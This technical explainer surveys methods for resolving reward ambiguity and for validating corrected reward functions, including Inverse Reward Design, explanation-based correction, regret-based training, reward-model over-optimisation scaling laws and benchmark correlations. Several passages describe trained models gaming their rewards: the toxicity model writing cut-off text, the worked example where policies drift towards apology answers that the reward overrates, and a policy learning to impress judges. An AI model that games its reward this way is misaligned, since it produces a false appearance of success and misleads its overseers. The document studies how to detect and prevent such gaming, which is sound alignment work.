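More recordings from the same source may not help. Mahmud and colleagues varied the number of recorded runs from 2 to 2,048 and tested how well the learned rewards ranked runs in new environments. Accuracy stopped improving at 128 runs for rewards that were weighted sums of features, and at 1,024 for neural networks, because the extra runs repeated the same situations. Someone could record a missing situation, such as a dog alone, but they would have to think of it first, and some situations are too dangerous to stage. The alternatives are to act cautiously while several reward functions still fit, or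 to ask people for a different kind of evidence.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Handwritten rewards are also ambiguous, because designers test them only in situations they have thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in those situations, not as a definition of the task in every situation.

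In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her tests contain dirt and grass but no lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise the lava that the robot later encounters.

The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour she likes in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

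The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at a high β she almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible the candidate was before Alice wrote anything. The result is called the posterior.

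Suppose the training environment has a dirt path and a route across four squares of grass. Alice can write a proxy that sends the robot along the path or one that sends it across the grass, and she writes the first. If each square of grass is truly worth −1 point, the path is worth 0 and the grass route is worth −4, so at β = 1 she would write this proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%. If each square is truly worth +1 point, the probability is 1.8%. With equal priors on these two possibilities, the robot can be 98.2% sure that grass is bad.

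Now suppose a square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10, with equal priors. Neither training route crosses lava, so its value doesn't affect which proxy Alice would write, and each possibility still has a probability of one third. A robot that takes her reward function literally would treat lava as worth 0, while a robot using Inverse Reward Design would remain uncertain about its value.

#### Caution and its cost

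The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose a shortcut over one square of lava would save 3 points' worth of travel. The three possible lava values average 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case. It samples candidate reward functions from the posterior and, at each step, uses the lowest reward that any of them gives. Lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes round.

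If the square is really worth 10, going round it leaves the robot 13 points worse off. This is the main drawback of worst-case planning, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

An engineer can also choose a degree of caution between planning for the average and planning for the worst case. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one tile has an unknown reward, with a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. Planning with the average reward gives a value of 8.0 for crossing the tile and 5.2 for going round it. If the planner subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the value of crossing falls to 2.7, so the agent goes round.

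Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to all of one candidate's rewards can change which candidate looks worst. The best reference point that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried gave the robot's average behaviour in training a value of zero under every candidate. An uncertain robot then tends to do what it did in training. They suspect this reference point worked because the test environments were similar to the training ones.

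#### Simulated designers and real ones

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a set of grid worlds with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test maps. In one version, the robot had a lava detector, but training gave no information about how much weight to give it. In another, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava in both versions.

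In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square. The cautious robot still drove onto lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. Both robots did worse when they first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Running the method exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations, assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of features, and simulated the designers.

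In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan tested a similar model with people. Thirty participants designed rewards for grid worlds and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. In one condition they wrote a single reward for all the training environments. In the other they wrote a separate reward for each environment, and the method combined these into one posterior. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and the result had 69.8% less regret in new environments.

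The advantage was greatest when each environment contained some of the relevant features but not all of them. The study is good evidence that people can express a known goal more easily in pieces. But the researchers showed participants the trajectory their reward should produce, so the study didn't test whether participants would notice something missing from the goal.

### Asking the designer questions

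*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single written reward with a series of questions. In its example, Alice is designing a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight on offer, a $7 nonstop. She never sets a penalty for overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Inverse Reward Design can therefore infer only that the $7 flight is the best available, and not how much she minds flying overnight.

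In the active version, Alice chooses between two reward functions that lead to worse flights, one a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the method infers that she dislikes flying overnight.

The method selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known. The subtraction rules out questions whose answers are hard to predict only because Alice finds the options about equally good. She can answer by picking from a short list of reward functions or by setting a few weights while the others stay fixed.

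Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight booking and a navigation task, with 20 questions per run. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen questions with few options led to less regret in new environments than standard Inverse Reward Design. Questions chosen to be informative did much better than random ones.

In another test, the true reward depended on interactions between features. When the candidate rewards included only weighted sums of single features, the posterior became narrow, but regret in new environments was still high. A narrow posterior therefore shows only that few candidates are still plausible, and the true reward may never have been a candidate.

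The designers in these tests were also simulated. Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method can't learn about a feature absent from the training environment. If there is no lava, changing the weight on lava doesn't change any route, so Alice's answers can't depend on it. The questions help with features that are present but never change which choice is best, as with the overnight flights.

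### When more data does help

Some ambiguity comes from having too few examples. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) show this with language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of texts, one written by the trained model and one by the original. They added the pairs in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

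To test these rewards, they trained the original model on the average reward from each round's posterior. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which the model wrote repetitive or cut-off text that avoided toxic words but lost the topic. With rewards from later rounds, the text stayed coherent and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. More pairs of the same kind were enough here because the existing pairs were informative but too few. In the car example, by contrast, recording more pedestrians with dogs would never show what to do about a dog alone.

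The posterior also narrowed when Bou and colleagues tried to recover a reward for helpfulness, but the reward learned with an 8-billion-parameter model ranked only 72.9% of pairs correctly. They considered only weighted sums of the language model's internal features, so they may have had the same problem as Mindermann and colleagues.

Their posterior was also more uncertain about text unlike the training data, with a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and distance from that data. In a weighted sum, uncertainty grows automatically as the feature values get larger, which probably explains much of this correlation. The uncertainty is still useful as a warning about unfamiliar text, but it can't detect errors the reward function makes on familiar text.

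### Asking the agent to explain its reward

Mahmud and colleagues narrow the candidates by having a person check the agent's reasons. Their method, REVEALE, works as follows:

1. It computes a posterior from ranked runs and selects the most probable reward function.
2. A tester picks a recorded situation. The agent reports its reward there and how much each feature contributes.
3. If the explanation is wrong, the agent shows another one, from a different reward function in the posterior. The tester indicates which is closer to the right reasoning.
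4. The method rules out reward functions that conflict with the answer, selects the most probable one left, and repeats the check.

Suppose the car has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs. When the tester asks about a pedestrian walking two dogs, the explanation gives little weight to the dogs themselves, which reveals the mistake.

#### How seven answers could remove 99% of the ambiguity

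If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one possible explanation of it is its gradient, which is the list of weights, w. Each weight is how much the reward changes when that feature increases by 1. A tester who could write out the correct explanation would therefore identify the correct reward function in one answer. Ranking two explanations is easier but gives less information.

Suppose the agent shows explanations e₁ and e₂, both scaled to length 1, and the tester prefers e₁. The true weights should then have a higher cosine similarity with e₁ than with e₂, which means

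w · (e₁ − e₂) > 0

The boundary of this condition is a flat surface through the origin, with half of the possible weights on each side, so one answer rules out half of them. If every later answer halves what remains, k answers leave 1/2ᵏ of the original weights. Seven answers leave 1/128, which means they rule out more than 99%.

This argument assumes that the tester never makes a mistake and judges similarity the same way the method measures it. It also assumes that the explanations are random vectors, an assumption that Mahmud and colleagues say may not hold in practice.

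When there are few features, repeated halving also overestimates how much the answers rule out. With two features and random pairs, the answers rule out many of the same weights, so on average 1/8 of the possible weights remain after seven answers. This average approaches 1/128 as the number of features grows. Even then, some of the remaining weights could define a reward function that trains a dangerous policy.

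The experiments needed many more answers than seven. Accuracy reached its maximum at 64 ranked pairs for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

#### Five test environments

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated environments where the training runs were misleading:

- **WaterWorld:** The water is always in the same places during training, so the agent may learn to avoid those places instead of water.
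- **DogWalk:** This is the car example.
- **LavaLand:** As in the 2017 experiments, there is no lava in training.
- **AVNav:** A car plans a route. The recorded roads with good mobile reception also tend to have a history of accidents.
- **CoinRush:** Coins and enemies have fixed colours in training but not in the tests.

They compared the gradient with two other kinds of explanation: saliency maps, which give only the size of each feature's effect, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the reward in similar states. The table shows the average true return in the test environments when the tester ranked pairs of explanations.

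| Environment | Ranked runs only | Gradient | Saliency map | LIME | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought the return close to the best possible in every environment except AVNav. Saliency maps made the return much worse in DogWalk because they don't show whether a feature's effect is positive or negative. The tester could confirm that dogs mattered but not that the car should stop for them. Saliency maps worked perfectly in WaterWorld because the agent only had to learn which feature mattered.

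In LavaLand, the tester can correct the weight on lava even though lava never appears in training, because the gradient includes that weight. This is an advantage over asking Alice about reward functions, but it works only because the agent already has a feature for lava.

Mahmud and colleagues don't report a study with human testers. A person might find it hard to compare 64 pairs of weight lists without mistakes, and in the version for weighted sums, one wrong answer could permanently rule out the true reward.

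### Asking people for their reasons

People can also explain their own preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that should pick up the larger of two cubes. If the larger cube is red in every comparison, the reward model may learn to prefer red. A person can prevent this by adding "because the cube is larger" to their stated preference.

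Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a vector, ψ. A second network turns each run into a vector, φ, which the method splits into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

φ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ + remainder

For example, if φ = (3, 4) and the reason is ψ = (1, 0), the part of φ along the reason is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). Training requires the part along the reason to explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainders of the two runs towards equal scores, so that colour can't explain the choice.

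The researchers trained reward models on two tasks, one with a larger red cube and one with a larger blue cube, and then swapped the colours. Without reasons, the model ranked 60% of the picking runs and 82% of the placing runs correctly. With reasons and the stricter version, it ranked 82% of the picking runs and 94% of the placing runs correctly. When they trained on four tasks, the improvement on picking was smaller, and accuracy on a pulling task fell from 90.7% to 86.0%.

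Not every label needs a reason. Accuracy on the picking task was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the pairs had one. But a program supplied all the reasons in these tests, and it always named the right cause. People may give vague reasons or be wrong about why they prefer something, and Hwang and colleagues list noisy reasons as a limitation.

### Training one policy for many rewards

The methods above try to find out which reward function is right, or avoid situations where the candidates disagree. *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) instead trains a policy that does reasonably well under all the plausible candidates.

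Under one definition, a reward function is aligned with a task if any policy with a high enough return succeeds and any policy with a low enough return fails. Policies in between may do either. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) simplifies this by calling a reward function task-aligned if every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one. A task-aligned reward function can therefore rank the acceptable policies in the wrong order, and a policy can be acceptable without being the best.

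PAGAR starts from expert demonstrations. Its candidates are all the reward functions under which the demonstrations score close to the best possible policy, within a threshold that the engineer sets. Nobody knows which candidates are task-aligned, so PAGAR looks for the policy that minimizes the largest regret under any candidate.

Suppose the car meets a dog alone. It loses 1 point if it stops. If it hits the dog, it loses 20 points if dogs matter and none if they don't.

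| Policy | Regret if dogs don't matter | Regret if dogs matter | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The car should stop. Unlike the worst-case planning in Inverse Reward Design, comparing policies by regret doesn't need a separate reference point, because regret already measures each policy against the best one under the same reward.

The result depends heavily on the candidate reward functions. If they include one that subtracts 20 points for hitting a leaf, the car will also stop for leaves, unless the demonstrations show the expert driving over them. If the threshold for fit is too loose, the candidates may include a reward function and its exact opposite, and then no policy does well under both. If the threshold is so strict that only the best-fitting reward function remains, PAGAR gives the same result as ordinary learning from demonstrations.

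In practice, PAGAR trains two policies and a reward function in turn. The antagonist policy learns to do as well as possible under the current reward. The protagonist, the policy the engineer will use, learns from the same reward. PAGAR then changes the reward function to widen the gap between the two policies' scores, but the function must keep scoring the demonstrations well.

In one small example, an agent must reach each of two places with at least 50% probability. The reward function that best fits the demonstrations counts only one of the places, and the best policy under it reaches the other less than 25% of the time. With a loose enough threshold, PAGAR finds a policy that meets both requirements.

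Zhou and Li prove that PAGAR finds an acceptable policy if the candidate rewards include a task-aligned one, the aligned rewards separate good policies from bad ones clearly enough, and some policy has low regret under every candidate. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward can't check these conditions. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict threshold and adjusting it according to the results, so someone still has to judge whether the trained policy does the task.

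#### What the experiments found

The main tests used mazes in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it. In one, it has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a target. With either ten demonstrations or one, PAGAR learned good policies in fewer steps than the imitation methods it was built on. In another test, the demonstrations came from a maze with one wall, but the agents trained in mazes with more walls or several rooms, and PAGAR outperformed three other methods. This is its most relevant result for reward ambiguity, because a reward that merely fits the original maze is likely to fail in a different one.

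Results on simulated walking and running robots were less striking. PAGAR often matched the performance of other methods with less training, and on one running task it needed half as many iterations. In combination with RECOIL, a method that learns from fixed data, average scores rose on three of four tasks. The largest rise was from 80.8 to 92.9, but RECOIL's standard deviation on that task was 17.6 and there were only four seeds. These tasks also have no clear line between success and failure, so they are a weak test of task alignment.

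PAGAR's main output is a policy, so an engineer who needs a corrected reward function to train other agents would still have to choose one of the candidates.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same idea to choose training situations. An agent that has learned the wrong goal has high regret in situations where that goal conflicts with the right one, so selecting high-regret situations makes these conflicts more common in training. For the car, this would mean more dogs without owners. But measuring the regret requires a reward function that is already correct about dogs, so this approach corrects what the agent has learned, not the reward function.

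### What each method asks of people

| Method | What people provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Reward Design | A written reward and the environments it was designed for | Avoids unfamiliar things even if they are good |
| Active Inverse Reward Design | Choices between reward functions (20 in the tests) | Can't learn about features absent from training |
| REVEALE | Ranked runs and judgements of explanations (64 or 256 ranked pairs in the tests) | Needs a tester who can reason about features |
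| ReCouPLe | Preference labels, some with reasons | Relies on the reasons being right |
| PAGAR | Demonstrations (one or ten in the maze tests) and a threshold | May have no task-aligned reward among its candidates |

Inverse Reward Design requires the least additional input, since the designer has already written a reward. It works well when a robot can avoid anything unfamiliar and still do its job, but is a poor choice for a robot that has to work in new places every day. If the designer is available, asking them a few well-chosen questions can settle trade-offs between familiar features with less loss of performance.

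For a feature that never varies on its own in the data, such as the dogs, explanations and reasons are more promising. Reasons are probably easier for most people to give, because people don't have to read a list of weights to give them. PAGAR is more suitable when you have a few demonstrations and nobody to answer questions.

If the agent has no feature for lava, its explanation can't show a weight for lava, so the tester has nothing to correct. In that case, cautious planning still reduced the number of robots that drove onto lava, because it could use the raw sensor readings.

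## Judging a realigned reward by the behaviour it trains

Engineers usually check a corrected reward function on comparisons that they held back while fitting it. If it ranks 95% of them as people did, it fits comparisons of that kind well. But training then moves the policy towards the behaviour that the function scores highest, which may be rare in the comparisons. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't guarantee a good policy.

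### A tiny average error and a large regret

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose a language model responds to a factual question in one of three ways, and the corrected reward has this fault:

| Answer | Share of answers | True reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
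| Correct | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| An apology and nothing else | 1% | −1 | 3 |

The corrected reward is wrong by an average of only 0.04 points per answer. When people compare two answers of different kinds sampled from the model, the reward's ranking matches theirs 96% of the time.

Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher β means a weaker penalty, so the reward changes the policy more. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) describes training from human feedback in the same way and concludes that it can amplify errors in a learned reward.

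The last column of the next table gives the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the new model differs from the original. It is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new model's answers.

| β | Correct answers | Apologies | Average corrected reward | Average true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0 |
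| 0.5 | 61% | 3% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 66% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 45% | 49% | 1.92 | −0.04 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 11% | 88% | 2.76 | −0.78 | 3.78 |

At β = 3 the regret is 1.78 out of a maximum of 2. The corrected reward increases with each row of the table, so an engineer watching only that number would think training was going well.

Making the fault rarer delays the problem but does not prevent it. If only one answer in 10,000 were an apology, the average error would fall to 0.0004, but apologies would still overtake correct answers at a β of about 4.3 instead of 2.0. A low average error is therefore reassuring only if there is also a limit on how far training can move the policy.

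### When a proxy can be hacked at all

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly all imperfect proxies are hackable when policies can act at random.

Their cleaning robot example shows why randomness matters. The true reward is 1 for each of the three rooms cleaned, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. This proxy never reverses the ranking of two fixed plans, but it can when a plan involves chance. Suppose the robot rolls a die, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing. This plan averages 0.33 under the proxy and 0.5 under the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so switching from the kitchen plan to the die raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward.

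The general argument uses the same kind of gamble. Suppose two reward functions agree on the best and the worst policy. Under each reward, any other policy is worth as much as some gamble between those two. If the matching gamble has a 30% chance of the best policy under one reward and 70% under the other, a gamble with a 50% chance beats the policy under the first reward and loses to it under the second. Such reversals are impossible only if every policy matches the same gamble under both rewards, and then the rankings are identical. This argument covers robots that can pick a policy at random once and keep to it. Skalse and colleagues prove separately that the conclusion also holds for policies that randomise at every step.

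The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. If the set of policies is finite, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

This strict definition also counts excellent behaviour that scores badly under the proxy, even though training would be unlikely to find it. A hackable reward may therefore never cause problems in practice. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

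Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking in a way that is easier to test. For a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Checking for this requires only measuring how well each policy does the task. In the apology example, the correlation is 0.73 before training, and hacking starts somewhere between β = 1 and β = 2.

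### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rises and then falls as training continues. Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised language models against the proxies.

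They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: gain = d(a − bd)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

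Random noise in the proxy reward can't explain why the true reward falls under harder optimisation. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average in true reward. Harder optimisation therefore improves the answers by less than the proxy score rises, but it doesn't make them worse on average. A fall requires some other fault, such as a kind of bad answer that the proxy overrates.

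Larger proxies and more labels gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so their result is weak evidence that stronger models are safe to train on the same reward, and in simulations by Pan and colleagues, larger networks often exploited a flawed reward more.

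Direct alignment methods train the language model on preferences in one stage, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in these methods and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

#### How much more labels help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and training amounts to picking the best answer from those the comparisons covered. The gain is at most

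σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.90σ and a KL limit above 7.6 doesn't raise this ceiling. A million comparisons raise the ceiling only to 4.45σ. The limit on the KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units.

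The experiments to test this used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain followed the square root of ln M closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, but ln M itself fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiments are therefore better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. Because they selected or reweighted answers that the original model had already written, they can't show how a proxy fares when reinforcement learning finds new kinds of answer.

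Gold models are also limited because their scores count as the truth by definition. If a gold model overrates apologies, an apology counts as a good answer and the experiment records no hacking. Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, but the errors were independent. People tend to repeat the same mistakes, such as missing a false claim when it is stated confidently, and averaging more labels doesn't remove these errors.

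#### When a patch moves the problem

In the apology example, an engineer who notices the fault can correct the reward for apologies to −1. But if one answer in 1,000 flatters the user instead of answering, and flattery has the same true and corrected rewards that apologies had before the patch, it will overtake correct answers at a β of about 3.1. The patch lets training go about 60% harder before the next loophole takes over.

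Experiments have had mixed results. Wiliński and colleagues found that removing one feature, length, eliminated nearly all the damage from a frozen reward. In direct alignment, a correction for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Wang and colleagues cite research by Wolf and others in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less. A correction is more likely to last if the reward has few features, because there are fewer other ways to score well.

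### How well benchmarks predict the trained model

Testing each candidate reward by training a language model with it is expensive, so developers often compare reward models on a benchmark instead. Several studies have measured how well this works.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models after reversing different shares of the training labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the others as proxies. More accurate proxies generally produced better policies, but proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality. Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

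In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine reward models to choose the better and worse answers for training a copy of the same Llama model. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on an earlier set of human comparisons predicted fairly well how its trained model did in the vote, while its score on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with that result. With only nine models, the true correlation for human comparisons could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95.

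Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder benchmark from 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling and used 17 to train policies with PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers the preferences of individual users, made similar comparisons.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Correlation with results |
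|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| | PPO | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | Direct alignment, judged by people | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| | PPO, 14 reward models scoring above 49 | −0.72 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best-of-n | 0.26 (rank correlation) |
| | PPO | 0.37 (rank correlation) |

The negative figure follows from the individual results that Malik and colleagues list, if three reward models that scored 42 or less are left out. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Nine reward models from the same family as the policy, trained on similar prompts, scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, and all of them raised the policy's average to about 60. Three reward models built on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores, from 69.4 to 72.9, but policies trained with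 them averaged only 54.5 to 56.4.

The same three Llama-based reward models gave the best results of the 17 with best-of-16 sampling. Best-of-n is therefore an unreliable substitute for training, even though it uses the reward to choose between the policy's own answers. It stays close to the original policy, whereas PPO can move the policy towards answers on which the reward model is less reliable. A low benchmark score is still a good reason to reject a reward model, since the three lowest-scoring models produced the worst or nearly the worst policies.

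Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a reward model distinguishes between answers. A model that scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 ranks them correctly but provides only a weak training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that training depends on both accuracy and the spread of scores across a policy's answers to the same prompt.

An engineer can make a benchmark more informative by using prompts from the intended task and several answers to each. For PPO, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions by comparing very good answers with average ones, probably because the policy produces more good answers as it improves. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted human votes slightly better than its average did. A policy can exploit one weak area even if the reward is accurate everywhere else.

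### Six tests, in order

These tests start once the engineer has trained one policy on the corrected reward. The engineer should decide how long to train and what counts as success before training begins, so that a disappointing result doesn't lead to a more lenient test.

#### 1. Fresh comparisons from the new policy

People compare runs or answers from the new and old policies without seeing the reward scores or knowing which policy produced which. The engineer then checks how often the corrected reward agrees with their judgements. If it agrees much less often than it did on held-out data, the new policy has moved to behaviour that the reward misjudges.

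About 100 comparisons measure the agreement rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 to within 5. Detecting rare faults requires more comparisons. If 3% of answers are apologies, a sample of 20 will contain none about half the time, and a sample of 100 will contain none about 5% of the time. The comparisons take a few hours if each one takes seconds, and far longer if judges have to check facts or watch long runs. If the engineer later uses these comparisons to refit the reward, the next test needs new ones.

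Labels from a formula or a gold model can show whether the method works when the judge is consistent, but not whether real judges notice the fault or whether the policy has learned to impress them.

#### 2. True success in unseen situations

The engineer measures the result directly, in situations not used in training or reward fitting. For the robot arm, the engineer tests new doors, lighting and starting positions, and a person or a sensor checks whether the door is open. These tests detect rewards that match the task only in familiar conditions. Another vision-language model is a poor substitute for the person, because it may give the same false positives as the reward.

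Physical trials are slow, and a small number proves little. An arm that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. A door sensor also can't detect whether the arm damaged the frame, so someone should watch at least some of the successful runs.

#### 3. Retraining with new seeds

To test a corrected reward, the engineer freezes it and trains several new policies from the original starting point. If some fail, the first result may have been luck, or the reward may have worked only because it changed while the first policy was learning. The repaired rewards of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues passed this test in the three larger environments.

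Each seed requires another full training run. For Malik and colleagues, a PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, while scoring a reward model of similar size on the benchmark took about eight minutes. If the budget allows, one of the runs should use a different learning algorithm, since Booth and colleagues found that many handwritten rewards work with only one algorithm. Simulated labels are enough to measure variation between seeds, but they can't show whether refitting the reward to a different group of people would give the same result.

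#### 4. Longer training

A reward may be safe for the planned length of training and fail soon afterwards, as the repaired glucose reward eventually did. To check for this, the engineer continues one or more runs well past the planned end, saves the policy at regular intervals, and plots both the corrected reward and true success. If true success falls while the reward keeps rising, the policy is over-optimising the reward. The point where true success peaks shows how long a policy can train on this reward before its performance declines.

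In language tasks, people have to judge the saved policies. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, labellers compared reference summaries with those from policies optimised to different degrees. Judging ten saved policies with 400 comparisons each takes 4,000 labels, so it makes sense to start with a few policies spaced widely across training. Scoring with a gold model is much cheaper than paying labellers, but if the gold model shares some of the proxy's faults, its scores may peak later than the policy's actual quality does. Even a carefully measured curve applies only to the length of training tested.

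#### 5. A search for high-scoring failures

In this test, the engineer generates many outputs, sorts them by the corrected reward and asks people to examine the top of the list. For the apology fault, more than a third of random samples of 100 answers from the original model would contain no apologies. If the engineer sorted 8,192 answers instead, about 80 apologies would fill the top places. The test requires little beyond generating and scoring the outputs, and an engineer can run it on the original model before any training.

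Judging a realigned reward by the behaviour it trains works best when people look for a feature the failures share and then search for other examples of it. The policy's internal activations may help, because *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that they differ clearly between over-optimised and normal answers.

Searching the original model's outputs finds only behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. The search would probably miss a strategy that takes many coordinated steps, such as blocking a motorway ramp to keep the average speed high. The engineer should therefore repeat the search on policies produced by longer training. People also need to judge the behaviour, since a simulated judge can detect a failure only if its own reward already penalises that failure.

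#### 6. A comparison with leaving the reward alone

Finally, the engineer trains policies on the uncorrected reward with the same seeds and amount of training, then compares the policies trained on the corrected reward with these and with the starting policy. Without this comparison, improvements from extra training could look like benefits of the correction. It roughly doubles the amount of training, unless the engineer kept suitable runs from before the correction.

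Training with a reward model may not improve the starting policy, even if the reward model is well regarded. Frick and colleagues chose popular, high-performing reward models for their experiment, but four of the nine trained models scored 1,172 to 1,176 points, slightly below the 1,178 of the Llama model they started from. The differences were within the margin of error, but the reward models used to train these four had produced no detectable benefit.

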